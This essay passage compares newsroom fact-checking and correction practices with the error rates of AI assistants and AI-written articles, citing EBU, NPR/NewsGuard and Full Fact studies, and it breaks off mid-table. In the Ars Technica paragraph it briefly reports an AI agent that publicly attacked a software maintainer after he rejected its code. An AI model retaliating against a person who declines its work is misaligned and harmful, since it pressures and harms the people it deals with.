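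The USGS said it would modify its software, and one of its officials told iMediaEthics that a person would now have to confirm such alerts. iMediaEthics quotes no statement about a change to Quakebot. If the newspaper did not change Quakebot, the USGS measures protected it only against a repeat of the same fault. Other faults followed, including one in November 2020, when the agency's system mistook waves from an earthquake in Nevada for a magnitude 5.2 earthquake near Olancha, California.

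The USGS withdraws alerts by sending a "delete" email, which can also fail. In May 2015 staff quickly deleted several phantom earthquakes in California, but a software problem stopped the delete emails from reaching subscribers. In 2011 an analyst accidentally deleted a real earthquake, and subscribers received the deletion but no message restoring it. A newsroom that acted on these emails automatically would have left false reports up in the first case and removed a true one in the second. The agency could screen its alerts more strictly, but says that in its experience this holds back alerts about real earthquakes.

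### Why a template is easier to audit

Outsiders could work out a likely cause of both mistakes within a day or so. Someone with access to the data and the rules can trace a wrong sentence to the field or line of code that produced it, and running the same record through the program again reproduces the mistake. Once a programmer corrects the rule, every later story uses the corrected version. The newsroom can also run its old data through the new rule to find earlier stories with the same error, though it still has to correct each one and tell subscribers.

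A newsroom can test a template before launch by feeding it a loss, a missing forecast or a future date and reading the output. This only catches errors in the cases somebody thinks to try, and apparently nobody at the AP had allowed for a forecast made before a share split.

A newsroom that uses a language model can keep the source document, the instructions and the output, but may still be unable to tell why the model invented a quotation. The model may get the same document right on the next attempt. An instruction not to invent quotations may make such errors rarer without ruling them out, and it can change other parts of the output. When the supplier replaces the model, earlier test results may no longer apply. Consumer Reports' *AI x Journalism Summit 2026* (2026) describes a workshop where the examples of recent failures included newsrooms' own AI tools inventing quotes in summaries.

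Spot checks also reveal less about a language model than about a template. If a template misstates every loss as a profit, an editor who reads one story about a loss has found the fault in all of them. A model's mistakes may have no common cause, so a sample only gives an estimate of how many there are. If an editor reads 100 randomly chosen stories out of 4,400 and finds no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 3% at the usual 95% confidence level, which would mean roughly 130 false stories.

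Applying fixed rules to the model's output can recover some of the template's advantages. For example, the workshop's speakers recommended checking quotations against the source document. Software can do part of this by searching the document for each quoted sentence and holding the story if there is no match. Such a rule is as easy to test as the date check Quakebot lacked, though it won't detect a genuine quotation attributed to the wrong person.

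### Human checks today

The AP now requires more checking for AI output than it planned for its earnings stories. Its 2023 rules told staff to treat anything from a generative AI tool as unvetted source material and not to use it for publishable copy, according to Poynter (2023). Barrett's *Standards around generative AI* made the agency's journalists responsible for accuracy. By July 2026 the AP had widened the permitted uses. MediaPost's *AP Revises Its AI Newsroom Guidelines* (2026) lists translation, transcription, early research, headlines and story summaries among them, but says a journalist must review all AI output and AI cannot replace original reporting or fact-checking. These details may already be out of date, because Patrick White's *AP Updates Newsroom Standards on AI* (2026) lists another AP announcement on the subject in October.

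It makes sense to spot-check template stories and fully review language-model output, because the two fail in very different ways. A.V. Club's *AI Policy* is stricter and bans AI-written articles altogether. Poynter's *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025), a model text for newsrooms to adapt, makes journalists responsible for everything they publish but allows chatbot answers that nobody has read first, provided that the tool has safeguards and editors monitor it regularly. This is close to the AP's 2014 plan, but chatbot errors lack the traceability that made that plan reasonable.

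How well a rule that a person must review everything works also depends on how much time that person has. The Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, which draws on 20 media managers' accounts of how they are changing their workflows, reports that human oversight is increasingly under pressure. Review can fail even at a modest pace. In 2023, the technology site CNET had to correct AI-written articles that its editors had already approved.

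The business site Quartz seems to have gone much further. Waugh (2026), in *Quartz website mainly produced by one AI-assisted reporter*, counted at least 52 articles under one writer's name on 8 October, on subjects from dog breeds to cybersecurity, and estimated the writer's output at around 20,000 words a day. Most of the site's AI-assisted articles appear to be rewrites of other outlets' reports. In an eight-hour day, a writer publishing 52 articles would have about nine minutes to find each story, produce the text and check it against the source, and reading 20,000 words once would take well over an hour of that day.

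Waugh gives no error rate for Quartz, and other people there may edit the copy. But the AP could publish thousands of stories with little review because they all had the same structure and used data from one supplier. Quartz's articles have no such structure, so finding a mistake in one is little help in finding the next. Readers can't easily report mistakes to the writer because the site gives no email address for doing so.

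## The Jayson Blair affair and rules on sources and quotations

An editor can check a story's arithmetic and logic, but usually has only the reporter's word for what a source said. To make reporters' accounts more reliable, newspapers require them to name their sources or give an editor a good reason not to, to look for a second source, and to put only a speaker's actual words in quotation marks. *The New York Times* had such rules in 2003, when it found that Jayson Blair, one of its reporters, had been breaking them for months.

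### How Jayson Blair got past his editors

Jayson Blair resigned from the *New York Times* on 1 May 2003, aged 27. PBS NewsHour's *New York Times Creates New Public Editor Position* (2003) reports that he had filed at least three dozen plagiarised or fabricated stories between October 2002 and April 2003. According to the newspaper's investigation, he often pretended to be reporting from places he had not visited, and took details from other newspapers and from photographs. One story described the father of Jessica Lynch, an American soldier rescued in Iraq, looking out over tobacco fields from his porch in West Virginia, though the porch had no such view.

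Editors missed this partly because an invented view reads as well as a real one. They also could have asked Blair who his sources were, but did not do so when he wrote a front-page story about the Washington sniper case based on unnamed law-enforcement officials. Blair had a long record of errors, and in 2002 one senior editor had urged the newspaper to stop him writing for it, but the editor who later supervised his national reporting did not know this history. Three outside journalists on the review committee blamed "a misguided pattern of tough supervision and lenient forgiveness", which had allowed Blair to stay at the newspaper and be promoted.

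A competitor, the *San Antonio Express-News*, exposed Blair by complaining that his story about the mother of a missing soldier closely resembled its own. Some of the people he wrote about, including the Lynch family, had seen that his stories were wrong but never complained.

The 28-member committee under assistant managing editor Allan Siegal published 57 pages of recommendations, most of them about management. The newspaper created two editing posts, a standards editor to review compliance with its rules and another editor to examine hiring and promotion, and it appointed a readers' representative. In 2004 it issued a written policy on confidential sources that required at least one editor to know each source's identity. It is hard to say how much fabrication these changes prevented, because a newspaper can count only the cases it catches.

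### The Associated Press's conditions for anonymous sources

A named source can complain about a misquotation, and readers can judge whether the person was likely to know. Anonymity removes both checks, so a newsroom has to replace them with its own. The AP's published standards allow a reporter to use material from an anonymous source only under three conditions:

- The material is information, not opinion or speculation, and is vital to the report.
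- The source will provide it only on condition of anonymity.
- The source is reliable and in a position to have direct knowledge of it.

At the AP, a news manager must know an anonymous source's identity and approve the use of the material. The story should explain why the source wanted anonymity. The AP also routinely looks for more than one source and may hold a story while it does so. In rare cases one source is enough, if that person is authoritative and gives information so detailed that its accuracy is not in question.

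On 15 November 2022 an explosion killed two people in a Polish village near the Ukrainian border. The AP relied on one anonymous senior American intelligence official for an alert that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland. Poland is a NATO member, so an attack on it could have drawn the whole alliance into the war. The next day the AP corrected the story, because the missile had most likely come from Ukraine's air defences. It dismissed the reporter the following week.

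The news site Semafor later published the newsroom's internal messages. The reporter passed on the tip and told colleagues that a manager had vetted the source. One editor asked whether to publish or wait for confirmation. Another favoured publishing because she couldn't imagine an American intelligence official being wrong about this. The alert went out within minutes.

The tip easily met the first two conditions, since it was vital information and no official was saying it on the record. The third was much more doubtful, because an official can be senior and reliable without having direct knowledge of where a missile came from. Roy Howard made the same mistake in 1918 when he trusted an admiral about an armistice. The approval step also seems to have failed, because the editors apparently treated vetting the source as approval of the story. The exception for single sources did not apply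 either, because the tip contained little detail. The AP's rule was sound, but it depended on someone stopping to apply it while competitors were chasing the same news.

### Invented quotations and an invented writer

Reporters who use language models can now break the old rules without meaning to. *AI in journalism*, a running list of such cases, reports that in 2026 *The New York Times* attributed a quotation to Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's opposition, that was really an AI-generated summary of his views (Tobitt, 2026). The newspaper had broken the rule on quotations, and the remedy was the ordinary one of finding the speech or interview and comparing the words.

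The technology site Ars Technica broke the same rule in February 2026. Its article covered Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a widely used programming library, and an AI agent that had published an attack on him after he rejected its code. The article attributed quotations to Shambaugh's blog that he had never written. After he pointed this out publicly, the site retracted the article and said that an AI tool had generated the quotations. The reporter said he had been ill, had used AI tools to extract passages from the blog, and had not checked the results against the original. The site already had a rule against publishing unlabelled AI-generated material, but the older rule would have been enough. Searching the public blog for each quoted sentence would have taken a minute or two.

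Editors who bought articles under the name Margaux Blanchard broke a more basic rule, that an editor should know who is supplying the information. In 2025 *Wired*, *Business Insider* and several other publications removed articles by this supposed freelance writer. *Wired*'s article, about couples who married inside the video game Minecraft, quoted a wedding officiant whom nobody could later find, and the magazine admitted that it had skipped its usual fact-check. Tobitt reports that *Wired* became suspicious over an invoice that did not match the writer's name. Blanchard also proposed a story about a former mining town in Colorado to Jacob Furedi, the editor of the magazine *Dispatch*, who found that the town did not exist.

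An invoice also exposed the fake author of a column in the *Mississippi Free Press*. Accounts departments have to confirm a writer's identity before paying, which commissioning editors who work only by email often fail to do. But this check was not designed to catch fabrication, and anyone who invents a contributor with a matching bank account will get past it. A phone call to one person quoted in each article would be harder to evade.

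### What 22 broadcasters found

Shambaugh could object because he read the article. People misquoted by an AI assistant will rarely see the answer, so researchers have to collect and check answers.

The largest such study of news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union, an alliance of public broadcasters. The BBC led the work. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions, taken from real searches by their audiences, to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Some added questions on local news. Then 271 journalists rated about 3,000 answers without knowing which assistant had written which. The main results cover 2,709 answers to the common questions.

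An issue counted as significant if it could materially mislead a reader. Of the answers, 45% had at least one significant issue, and 81% had at least one issue when minor ones were included. Serious sourcing problems, such as missing sources or claims that the cited page did not support, affected 31% of the answers. Major inaccuracies affected 20%, and 14% lacked important context. Of the 1,053 answers that contained a direct quotation, 12% had a significant problem with it.

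| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Gemini accounts for much of the headline figure. Without it, about 18% of answers would have had serious sourcing problems, and about 34% would have had any significant issue. The four assistants had similar rates of accuracy problems, at 18–22%.

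Outdated information was a common cause of error. Three assistants named Francis as the pope weeks after his death, and one of them, Copilot, gave the date of his death in the same answer. Some of the worst answers were about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake. The toll had risen from day to day, so articles from different days gave different figures, and an assistant had to pick the latest. Wire services have always had the same difficulty with death tolls, and they solve it by marking each new version of a story as a replacement.

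The study has several limits. The broadcasters judged how well assistants represented their own journalism, and they have a commercial and political interest in the result. They told the assistants to use their material "where possible", which most people would not do. The EBU thinks this instruction may explain why Gemini so often credited a broadcaster without linking to it. Evaluators found this fault in 54% of Gemini's answers and in no more than 4% of any other assistant's. Many broadcasters also lifted their technical blocks on AI crawlers for the test, which gave the assistants better access to good sources than usual. The team chose the questions well in advance, which left out most breaking news. Both choices probably made the assistants look better than they were in ordinary use.

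Journalists also did not rate 2,709 newspaper articles or pages of search results under the same criteria for comparison, and some of those would have failed too.

Newer models have replaced the ones in the study. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o at the time and had moved to GPT-5 before the EBU published its report. In the BBC's own tests, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% six months later, although the questions and product versions differed. The EBU said in *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025) that it hoped to continue the research on a rolling basis, but there appears to be no newer round. *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), Advanced Television's July report on an EBU event in Geneva, still gave the figures from October 2025.

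Forum AI has tested later models, putting more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. The closest equivalent in the EBU's data is the share of answers with any inaccuracy, large or small, which was about 48%. Errors were still common in May 2026. The lower rate might indicate some progress over the year, but the questions were different, and election questions may be harder than average.

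### Chatbots and state propaganda

A test in summer 2026 gave a more favourable result. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), the American broadcaster NPR worked with NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. They took 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025. They wrote a neutral question and a leading one about each story, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. NewsGuard put the 30 questions to six chatbots, and NPR entered them in four search engines.

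On average, the chatbots debunked the false story roughly three-quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise of the question about the monastery. They were also less likely than the search engines to fail completely. The AI summaries that search engines place above their results did worse than both. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Bing's debunked fewer than half.

The comparison with search engines depends on how NPR defined failure. A page of search results failed only if every relevant link repeated the falsehood, so one good link among nine bad ones was a pass. A chatbot failed completely only if its answer never challenged the claim, never analysed the sourcing accurately and reached the wrong conclusion. Both tests are lenient, because a search user still has to choose the good link and a chatbot user may have to read well into the answer to find any doubt.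 In Meta AI's answer about a false story that thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally, the first doubts appeared in the sixth paragraph.

Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the "failed" answers contained useful context and links. The first point is fair. NewsGuard had already investigated these false stories, so accurate information about them existed. A false story that no one has checked yet would be a harder test. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that AI tools make more mistakes when doubtful sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce, as is usual in the first hours of a crisis.

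The result fits with other recent work. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports a NewsGuard audit in which ten Western chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 24% of the time. The trend looked much worse a year earlier, when Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported that, by NewsGuard's count, chatbots were spreading false claims at twice the August 2024 rate, after companies let them search the web and made them less likely to decline a question.

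NPR had also taken part in the EBU study, but this time its reviewers judged the gist of each answer and did not check every sentence. The EBU's journalists marked down an answer for a false detail or a link that did not support the claim. An assistant can correctly say that Russia shelled the monastery and still misquote an official or credit the wrong newspaper. Together, the two studies suggest that by mid-2026 a chatbot was reasonable to use for a first check of a well-known rumour, but still too unreliable to copy quotations from.

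### Why a citation is not a source

A reporter's source is where the information came from, but an AI assistant's citation is a link the software attached to a sentence that may have come from somewhere else, including the model's weights. NPR cites a study from Washington University in St. Louis in which the cited pages did not support about one in nine factual claims in Google's AI summaries. Only a small fraction of the unsupported claims were fabricated, and the rest lacked citations. A reader who clicks the link still cannot tell a true but unsupported claim from an invented one.

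When asked about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine articles by the Belgian broadcaster VRT but used only three. One of the others was about an outbreak of mumps in 2012. Evaluators at the Finnish broadcaster Yle called such links "ceremonial citations". Long lists make an answer look well researched but harder to check. The journalists in the EBU study reported that checking a single answer could take several hours.

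Even when a linked page supports a claim, it may not be independent evidence for it. The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), which classifies the errors in the study, includes an answer about Greenland in which Gemini cited another answer by Gemini. Propagandists create such pages on purpose. NewsGuard found that Copilot supported a false claim about a petition against Taiwan's president by citing AmigoNews.net, one of a network of 13 fake news sites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes a much larger network, the Moscow-based Pravda, which published more than 3.6 million articles in a year. An assistant that judged claims by the number of pages repeating them would treat that repetition as confirmation.

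The name on a source can also be false. Meta AI attributed its story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had published no such story. Pro-Russian sites had circulated a video that imitated the magazine. The AP made a similar mistake in 2011 when it trusted the imitation General Electric website. In both cases, checking the real organisation's site would have helped.

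### What a two-source rule for machines would have to check

A second source is valuable only if it could have been right when the first was wrong. Suppose that any one outlet gets a certain kind of breaking story wrong with probability *p*, and that a second outlet simply copies the first with probability *s*. If the outlets otherwise make their mistakes independently, the chance that both are wrong is

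$$P(\text{both wrong}) = s\,p + (1 - s)\,p^2$$

If *p* is 10% and the second outlet never copies, the chance is 1%. If it copies half the time, the chance is 5.5%, and if it always copies, the second source adds nothing. Copying is normal in news because most outlets rely on the same few agencies. Software that counts links without tracing them to their origins will therefore greatly overestimate how well two links confirm a story.

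The table lists the checks a newsroom expects a reporter to make, each with an error it could have prevented. The errors by AI assistants come from the EBU study and its toolkit.

| Check | Error it could have prevented | Difficulty for software |
|---|---|---|
| The linked page supports the claim | ChatGPT gave precise figures for Chinese exports that were in neither of its sources | Moderate: a second model can compare the two texts, but will make some mistakes |
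| The quoted words are in the source, from the same speaker | Perplexity rewrote a union leader's remark about pay cuts and kept the quotation marks | Easy for exact words, harder for speakers and translations |
| The page is recent enough | Copilot said a bird flu vaccine trial was under way, citing an article from 2006 | Easy if the page has a reliable date |
| The two sources have different origins | Perplexity credited agency copy to the Belgian broadcaster RTBF | Hard if a site has removed the agency's credit |
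| The original source could know | The AP relied on an official about the missile in Poland | Very hard |

Automated checks of quotations, like reporters' own checks, can fail when news sites repeat an error. ChatGPT quoted Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister, as calling American tariffs a "stupid trade war". His words were "It's a very stupid thing to do", but several news outlets had written that he denounced a "stupid" trade war, and ChatGPT probably combined the two. A program that searched news articles for the full phrase would have caught this, but once enough sites have printed the false version, the same search will confirm it. For an important quotation, the software would need a transcript or recording, and should paraphrase if it can't find one.

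The last check in the table is the third of the AP's conditions, and experienced editors failed it in 2022. A model can look for clues, such as whether the article says how the source knows, or whether a named witness, a court record or an official statement supports the source's account. ChatGPT did something like this in the NPR test when it wrote that the figures for the Taiwanese petition seemed to come from Chinese state media, not audited data. Mike Caulfield, an expert on digital literacy at the University of Washington, told NPR that just asking a chatbot to look again at the evidence and sources usually produces a better answer. If so, companies could have their products do this automatically for news questions, though answers would be slower and more expensive.

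A strict rule would also suppress true stories, because many important reports begin with one newspaper and one source. An assistant that waited for a second outlet to confirm them independently would keep much good investigative journalism from its users. It would be better to report the story, attribute it to the newspaper, and say so if the newspaper relied on an anonymous official. Assistants don't reliably preserve such attributions. In one answer in the EBU study, Copilot took a Czech politician's praise for NATO from an interview and presented it as fact. An assistant that did the same with the AP's 2022 alert would have stated as fact one official's mistaken belief that Russia had hit Poland.

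## The New York Times corrections column and the correction of AI answers

The AP corrected its report about the missile in Poland within a day, and readers now expect as much from any serious news organisation. Earlier, many American newspapers had a long history of leaving their errors uncorrected, JaCoby writes in *The newspaper ombudsman*, a memoir of handling complaints at the *San Diego Union*. The people who had made a mistake usually decided whether to correct it. Newspapers tried to change this by giving someone else the job of finding errors and by printing corrections in a fixed place.

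### From invented cats to a fixed column

Ralph Pulitzer set up a Bureau of Accuracy and Fair Play at his *New York World* in 1913 because he feared the paper was blurring the line between true and false. Its first director, Isaac White, was a former police reporter and an expert on libel. Tate's *What do ombudsmen do?* describes how White noticed that half a dozen accounts of shipwrecks each included the rescue of the ship's cat, and asked the maritime reporter why.

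The reporter said that one of the wrecked ships had a cat and the crew had gone back for it. He built his story around the cat, and editors at other papers scolded their reporters for missing it. The next ship had no cat, but his rivals put one in to be safe. He left it out and was scolded himself, so now, he said, "when there is a shipwreck all of us always put in a cat."

Complaints would probably never have exposed this, because the cats harmed nobody and each story was plausible. Comparing the *World* with its competitors wouldn't have helped either, since their stories all included the cat. White found the pattern by looking at many stories together.

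In 1967, the journalists Ben Bagdikian and A. H. Raskin revived the idea of an in-house critic in separate magazine articles. That June, the *Courier-Journal* and *Times* of Louisville, Kentucky, appointed what JaCoby calls America's first newspaper ombudsman. The word comes from Sweden, where it meant an official who investigates complaints against the government. The Louisville ombudsman, a former city editor with 40 years' experience in the city, took readers' calls and wrote a blunt daily report for the editors.

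Ombudsmen's powers differed widely between newspapers. At the *Sacramento Bee*, editors could refuse to print a correction, but the ombudsman could then criticise them in his weekly column, which they soon learned hurt more than a correction. The *San Diego Union* had to print any correction JaCoby wrote. Reporters there did not always like this, and one called him an "avenging angel of darkness".

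The ombudsman's post spread slowly, partly because of its cost. Eight newspapers had an ombudsman in 1973, and there were 22 programmes by 1982. JaCoby cites one study in which people who had contacted his office generally felt better about the newspaper afterwards, while most of a random sample who had not contacted it felt the same. This is some evidence that complainants like a polite hearing, but it doesn't show that the newspaper became more accurate.

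In 1972 *The New York Times* began to print its corrections in a fixed place. Readers who had seen a mistake now knew where to look for the correction, and editors no longer had to decide how prominent each one should be.

### What a good correction states

If the *Eastmere Courier* had printed its false report about the mayor, a good correction might have read: "An article on Tuesday misidentified the man police arrested for fraud. He is a building contractor with the same surname as the mayor. Police have not arrested the mayor." This identifies the article and its date, states the error and gives the right facts. Someone who never saw the original could also understand it.

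The Wilson Quarterly's *Forget the Error* describes a study by Bugeja and Peterson, journalism professors at Iowa State University, in which only 30% of newspaper corrections included when the error had happened. Very few explained how it had happened, and almost none included what the newspaper would do to prevent another. A misspelled name needs no explanation, but one helps if the cause could have affected other stories, and the *Los Angeles Times* gave one when it corrected its report of the 1925 earthquake.

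Most newspapers in a survey from the early 2000s printed corrections on page A2 or A3. The *Grand Forks Herald* put them deep inside, next to the obituaries, which Newswatch's *New revelation* calls "unconscionable". Online, the correction belongs on the article itself, because people arrive from search engines and may never open a corrections page. Gracia also found that AI models tend to select corrected versions when these carry a date and a label, which is another reason to put the correction there.

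Some websites instead "scrub" a mistake by changing or deleting the article without saying so. Craig Silverman, a journalist cited in Nieman Reports' *Let's Talk*, objects that online errors don't disappear the way yesterday's newspaper does. People who read the false version also get no sign that anything has changed. Even when a site corrects a story openly, *Journalism corrections in theory and practice* (2019), News Co/Lab's review of existing research, concludes that the corrected version never reaches as many people as the original.

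### How rarely newspapers correct

Most American newspaper editors and reporters believe that newspapers always correct detected errors, according to survey research cited in Nieman Reports by Scott Maier, a journalism professor at the University of Oregon. Maier tested this belief at ten daily newspapers, including the *Philadelphia Inquirer* and the *Miami Herald*.

Researchers clipped 3,600 local news and feature stories. They wrote to one person named in each story who had first-hand knowledge of the events and asked them to list any factual errors. They mailed no questionnaires until they had collected all the stories from a newspaper, so that reporters wouldn't change their habits. Then they looked for published corrections.

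Accounts of the results mix up several numbers. Newswatch, for example, writes of "1,220 factual newspapers errors" in one paragraph and of 1,220 stories in another. Maier's article and Slate confirm that 1,220 is the number of stories.

| Number | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 3,600 | Stories in the sample |
| About 2,480 | Stories whose source replied (69%) |
| 1,220 | Stories in which the source found at least one factual error |
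| 2,615 | Factual errors in those 1,220 stories |
| 130 | Flawed stories whose source said they had told the newspaper |
| 23 | Flawed stories that the newspaper corrected, four of them among the 130 |

The ten newspapers corrected 1.9% of the flawed stories, and none corrected more than 4.2%. The common claim that 98% of *errors* went uncorrected probably comes from the title of Maier's paper, in which corrections represent "two percent of factual errors". The share of errors corrected must have been lower than 1.9% unless the corrected stories had unusually many errors. If each of the 23 corrections fixed one error, about 0.9% of errors were corrected.

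Maier also writes that over 59% of stories contained an error, while the table implies 49%. The higher figure comes from a larger survey of 22 newspapers, and it may include subjective complaints, such as misleading emphasis. The study of corrections counted only errors in hard facts, such as names and ages.

The 130 stories are the most damaging part of the study because the newspapers had been told about the errors. They corrected 3.1% of these stories and 1.7% of the others. With only four corrections among the 130, that difference could easily be chance, so telling the newspaper may have had no effect. Slate says these sources asked for corrections, but Maier says only that they had informed the newspaper. Some may have mentioned a wrong age to a reporter without expecting a printed correction.

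The study assumed that the sources were right. Some surely were not, and most of the errors were minor. A newspaper could reasonably leave many of them uncorrected, so Slate's suggestion that newspapers need fifty times as much space for corrections goes too far. The data are also two decades old. Even so, a corrections column was clearly a poor guide to how often the newspaper was wrong.

More corrections can be a good sign. *The New York Times* averaged one a day in 1982 and nine a day in 2004, when it was publishing a telephone number and an email address for complaints. When National Public Radio began to look seriously for its mistakes, it posted nearly as many corrections in a month as in the previous two years. *The Washington Post*'s ombudsman found a backlog of hundreds of correction requests in 2009, and the newspaper gave 30 editors and other staff "remedial training" to clear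 it.

### The price of admitting a mistake

Newspapers often argue that honesty about errors earns readers' trust. *The Corrections Dilemma* (Freitag, Gochee and colleagues, 2023) tested this claim with 2,862 Americans recruited online. Participants first read an imitation Twitter feed in which the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC) reported that a Canadian had left Toronto to become an executioner for the Islamic State. The CBC and *The New York Times* had both published that man's story and later retracted it.

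The researchers then randomly assigned participants to see a tweet in which the CBC retracted its story, a tweet in which an outsider questioned the source, both, or neither. All participants rated the claim and their trust in the CBC on four-point scales.

| What participants saw | Gain in accuracy of belief | Loss of trust in the CBC |
|---|---|---|
| CBC retraction | 0.86 | 0.11 |
| Outsider's question | 0.16 | 0.06 |
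| Retraction, then question | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Question, then retraction | 0.57 | 0.14 |

Without the retraction, 63% of participants thought the claim at least somewhat accurate. The share fell to 19% with the retraction and to 53% with the outsider's question. This comparison favours the CBC, because the CBC admitted in its tweet that the reporting was unreliable, while the outsider only raised doubts.

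The loss of trust was small, but the publisher bears it, while the gain goes to readers. The table also allows a rough estimate of a publisher's incentive to stay silent. Let *q* be the chance that an outsider questions the story. The extra loss of trust from retracting first is

$$\underbrace{(1-q)\times 0.11 + q\times 0.17}_{\text{retract}} \;-\; \underbrace{q\times 0.06}_{\text{stay silent}} = 0.11$$

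The terms in *q* cancel, so on these figures a publisher loses less by staying silent, even if it is certain that somebody will notice. This conflicts with the view of Dan Gillmor, a co-author of the study. MediaPost's *When The Press Slips Up* quotes his warning that it is "counterproductive" to abandon corrections on the grounds that someone else is bound to point out the error.

Gillmor may still be right. Nobody told the participants that the CBC had known of the mistake and hidden it. Learning this would probably have lowered their trust further. The estimate also leaves out lawsuits and long-term reputation. The experiment used a single story from an outlet few Americans know and measured trust only minutes later.

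Other evidence supports this, though. *Studying the downstream effects of fact-checking* (2023), which reports two experiments with 1,472 people in Chile, found that fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate but lowered their trust in the news. An earlier Swedish experiment, which Freitag and colleagues describe, found that a minor correction did not increase readers' trust in an article. People say in surveys that they value newspapers that admit mistakes, but they may not trust them more for it. In 1986, readers in San Diego told researchers that the newspaper made numerous errors, and cited its corrections as evidence.

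A conscientious newspaper can therefore look worse than a careless competitor. JaCoby's power to order a correction mattered because he didn't have to weigh the newspaper's reputation against the facts. Some countries go further and require certain corrections by law.

### AI-written articles at CNET and the Washington Sun

A software-written article can carry a correction like any other, as long as it stays at one web address. In January 2023 CNET reviewed 77 personal finance articles it had produced with an AI tool and corrected 41 of them. One had given a year's interest on $10,000 at 3% as $10,300 instead of $300.

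CNET's 53% correction rate is hard to compare with the 2% in Maier's study, because CNET rechecked every article after outsiders had criticised the project, whereas the ten newspapers mostly waited for complaints. Some of CNET's corrections were minor. If Maier's sources were right, a newspaper that rechecked 77 of its own stories as carefully might have had to correct nearly half of them.

The Washington Sun, a news outlet, bans AI from the writing and editing of its stories. Editor & Publisher's *Washington Sun removes, updates articles that improperly used AI* reports that the outlet found "a number of recent stories" that broke this rule. In December 2026, it deleted some, edited others to remove suspected AI text, and replaced at least one whole article with an editor's note.

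As with a canceled wire story, the best of these remedies is a note at the story's original web address. If the story is deleted, readers can't tell whether its facts were wrong or only the way it was written. Editing out suspected AI text can remove true sentences, and a reporter's replacement can repeat the language model's mistakes. The Sun enforced a rule about how its staff write, but readers don't learn from that alone which facts to stop believing.

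### An answer without an edition

The New York Times corrections column relies on all readers having seen the same text. But two people who ask an AI assistant the same question on the same morning may get different facts, and neither can look up the other's answer.

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026 by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, measured this variation. For ten weeks, Full Fact put the same questions to leading AI models every day. Its staff then rated repeated answers to 22 of the questions for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility, which covers balance on democratic questions. The questions ranged from simple facts to disputed subjects such as voter identification and support for asylum seekers.

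Many answers were reliable, and no model repeated the central falsehoods behind the more sensitive questions. But some answers presented outdated figures or policies as current. In a handful of cases a model was clearly inconsistent, and one model abandoned a coherent answer.

Several models also gave a single answer to questions on which the four nations of the United Kingdom have different rules. For example, a voter needs photo identification at a council election in England but not in Scotland. A correction to such an answer has to say where it applies.

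Asking every day makes a large difference to what a test can find. If an assistant gets a question wrong 10% of the time, and each answer is independent, a single test will miss the fault nine times out of ten. The chance of seeing at least one wrong answer in *n* attempts is

$$P(\text{at least one error}) = 1 - 0.9^{\,n}$$

The probability passes 95% after 29 attempts and reaches 99.9% after 70 (ten weeks of daily questions). The real figures are somewhat lower, because answers on successive days may draw on the same stale web page and so are not fully independent.

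This arithmetic also makes complaints hard to handle. When a user reports a false answer, an employee may ask the question again and get the right one, and the company may then close the case. Confirming a repair is even harder. A newspaper editor can check a correction by reading the article once, but the company needs about 300 answers in a row without the error to be 95% confident that the error rate has fallen below 1%.

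Publishing the truth elsewhere doesn't always stop chatbots from giving false answers either. In an August 2026 analysis, Full Fact listed chatbots' mistakes about claims it was checking, and found false answers both before and after its articles came out. In one case Grok, the assistant from Elon Musk's xAI, said that a fire in Glasgow was in Tel Aviv.

### What AI companies offer today

The main assistants, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, have buttons for rating or reporting an answer, often with space for a comment. These resemble the telephone number in *The New York Times*, but the user usually never learns whether the company agreed or changed anything. None of the main companies appears to keep a public log of the false answers it has corrected, or to notify the people who received them.

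The buttons are also a poor way to find false news. Maier's sources knew the facts at first hand, but only about one in ten told the newspaper about a mistake. Someone who asks an assistant about an arrest usually doesn't know the facts, and has no reason to report a false answer they believe. Ratings may measure whether an answer was pleasant or useful more than whether it was true.

The Decoder's *AI assistants fail basic fact checking in BBC news study* reports the BBC's suggestion that even the AI companies may not know the extent of their systems' errors. If so, the companies would have to look for errors without waiting for complaints, as White did. They are well placed to do this because they can compare thousands of answers on one subject, and a detail that keeps appearing without a source, like the ship's cat, would stand out.

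### What a correction log would need to record

Programmers keep public lists of faults in their software and thank people who report new ones. Nieman Lab's *Corrections are bug reports* (2009) describes a proposal by the journalism professor Jay Rosen and the programmer Dave Winer that news organisations treat mistakes the same way. An AI company could combine such a list with newspaper-style corrections.

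A public log of corrections to AI answers could not list every false answer. Google says its search summaries have 2.5 billion users a month, a figure that Full Fact's *A benchmark for AI to build trust* cites. If each user saw only one summary a month and one summary in a thousand was seriously wrong, the log would grow by 2.5 million entries a month. It would make more sense to list each false claim once, however many answers contained it and however they worded it. The log would also need a threshold for inclusion, such as any claim that accuses a named person of a crime, or any serious error that reached more than a thousand people.

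The table shows what an entry might contain if an assistant had repeated the *Courier*'s false report. All the details are invented.

| The log records | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
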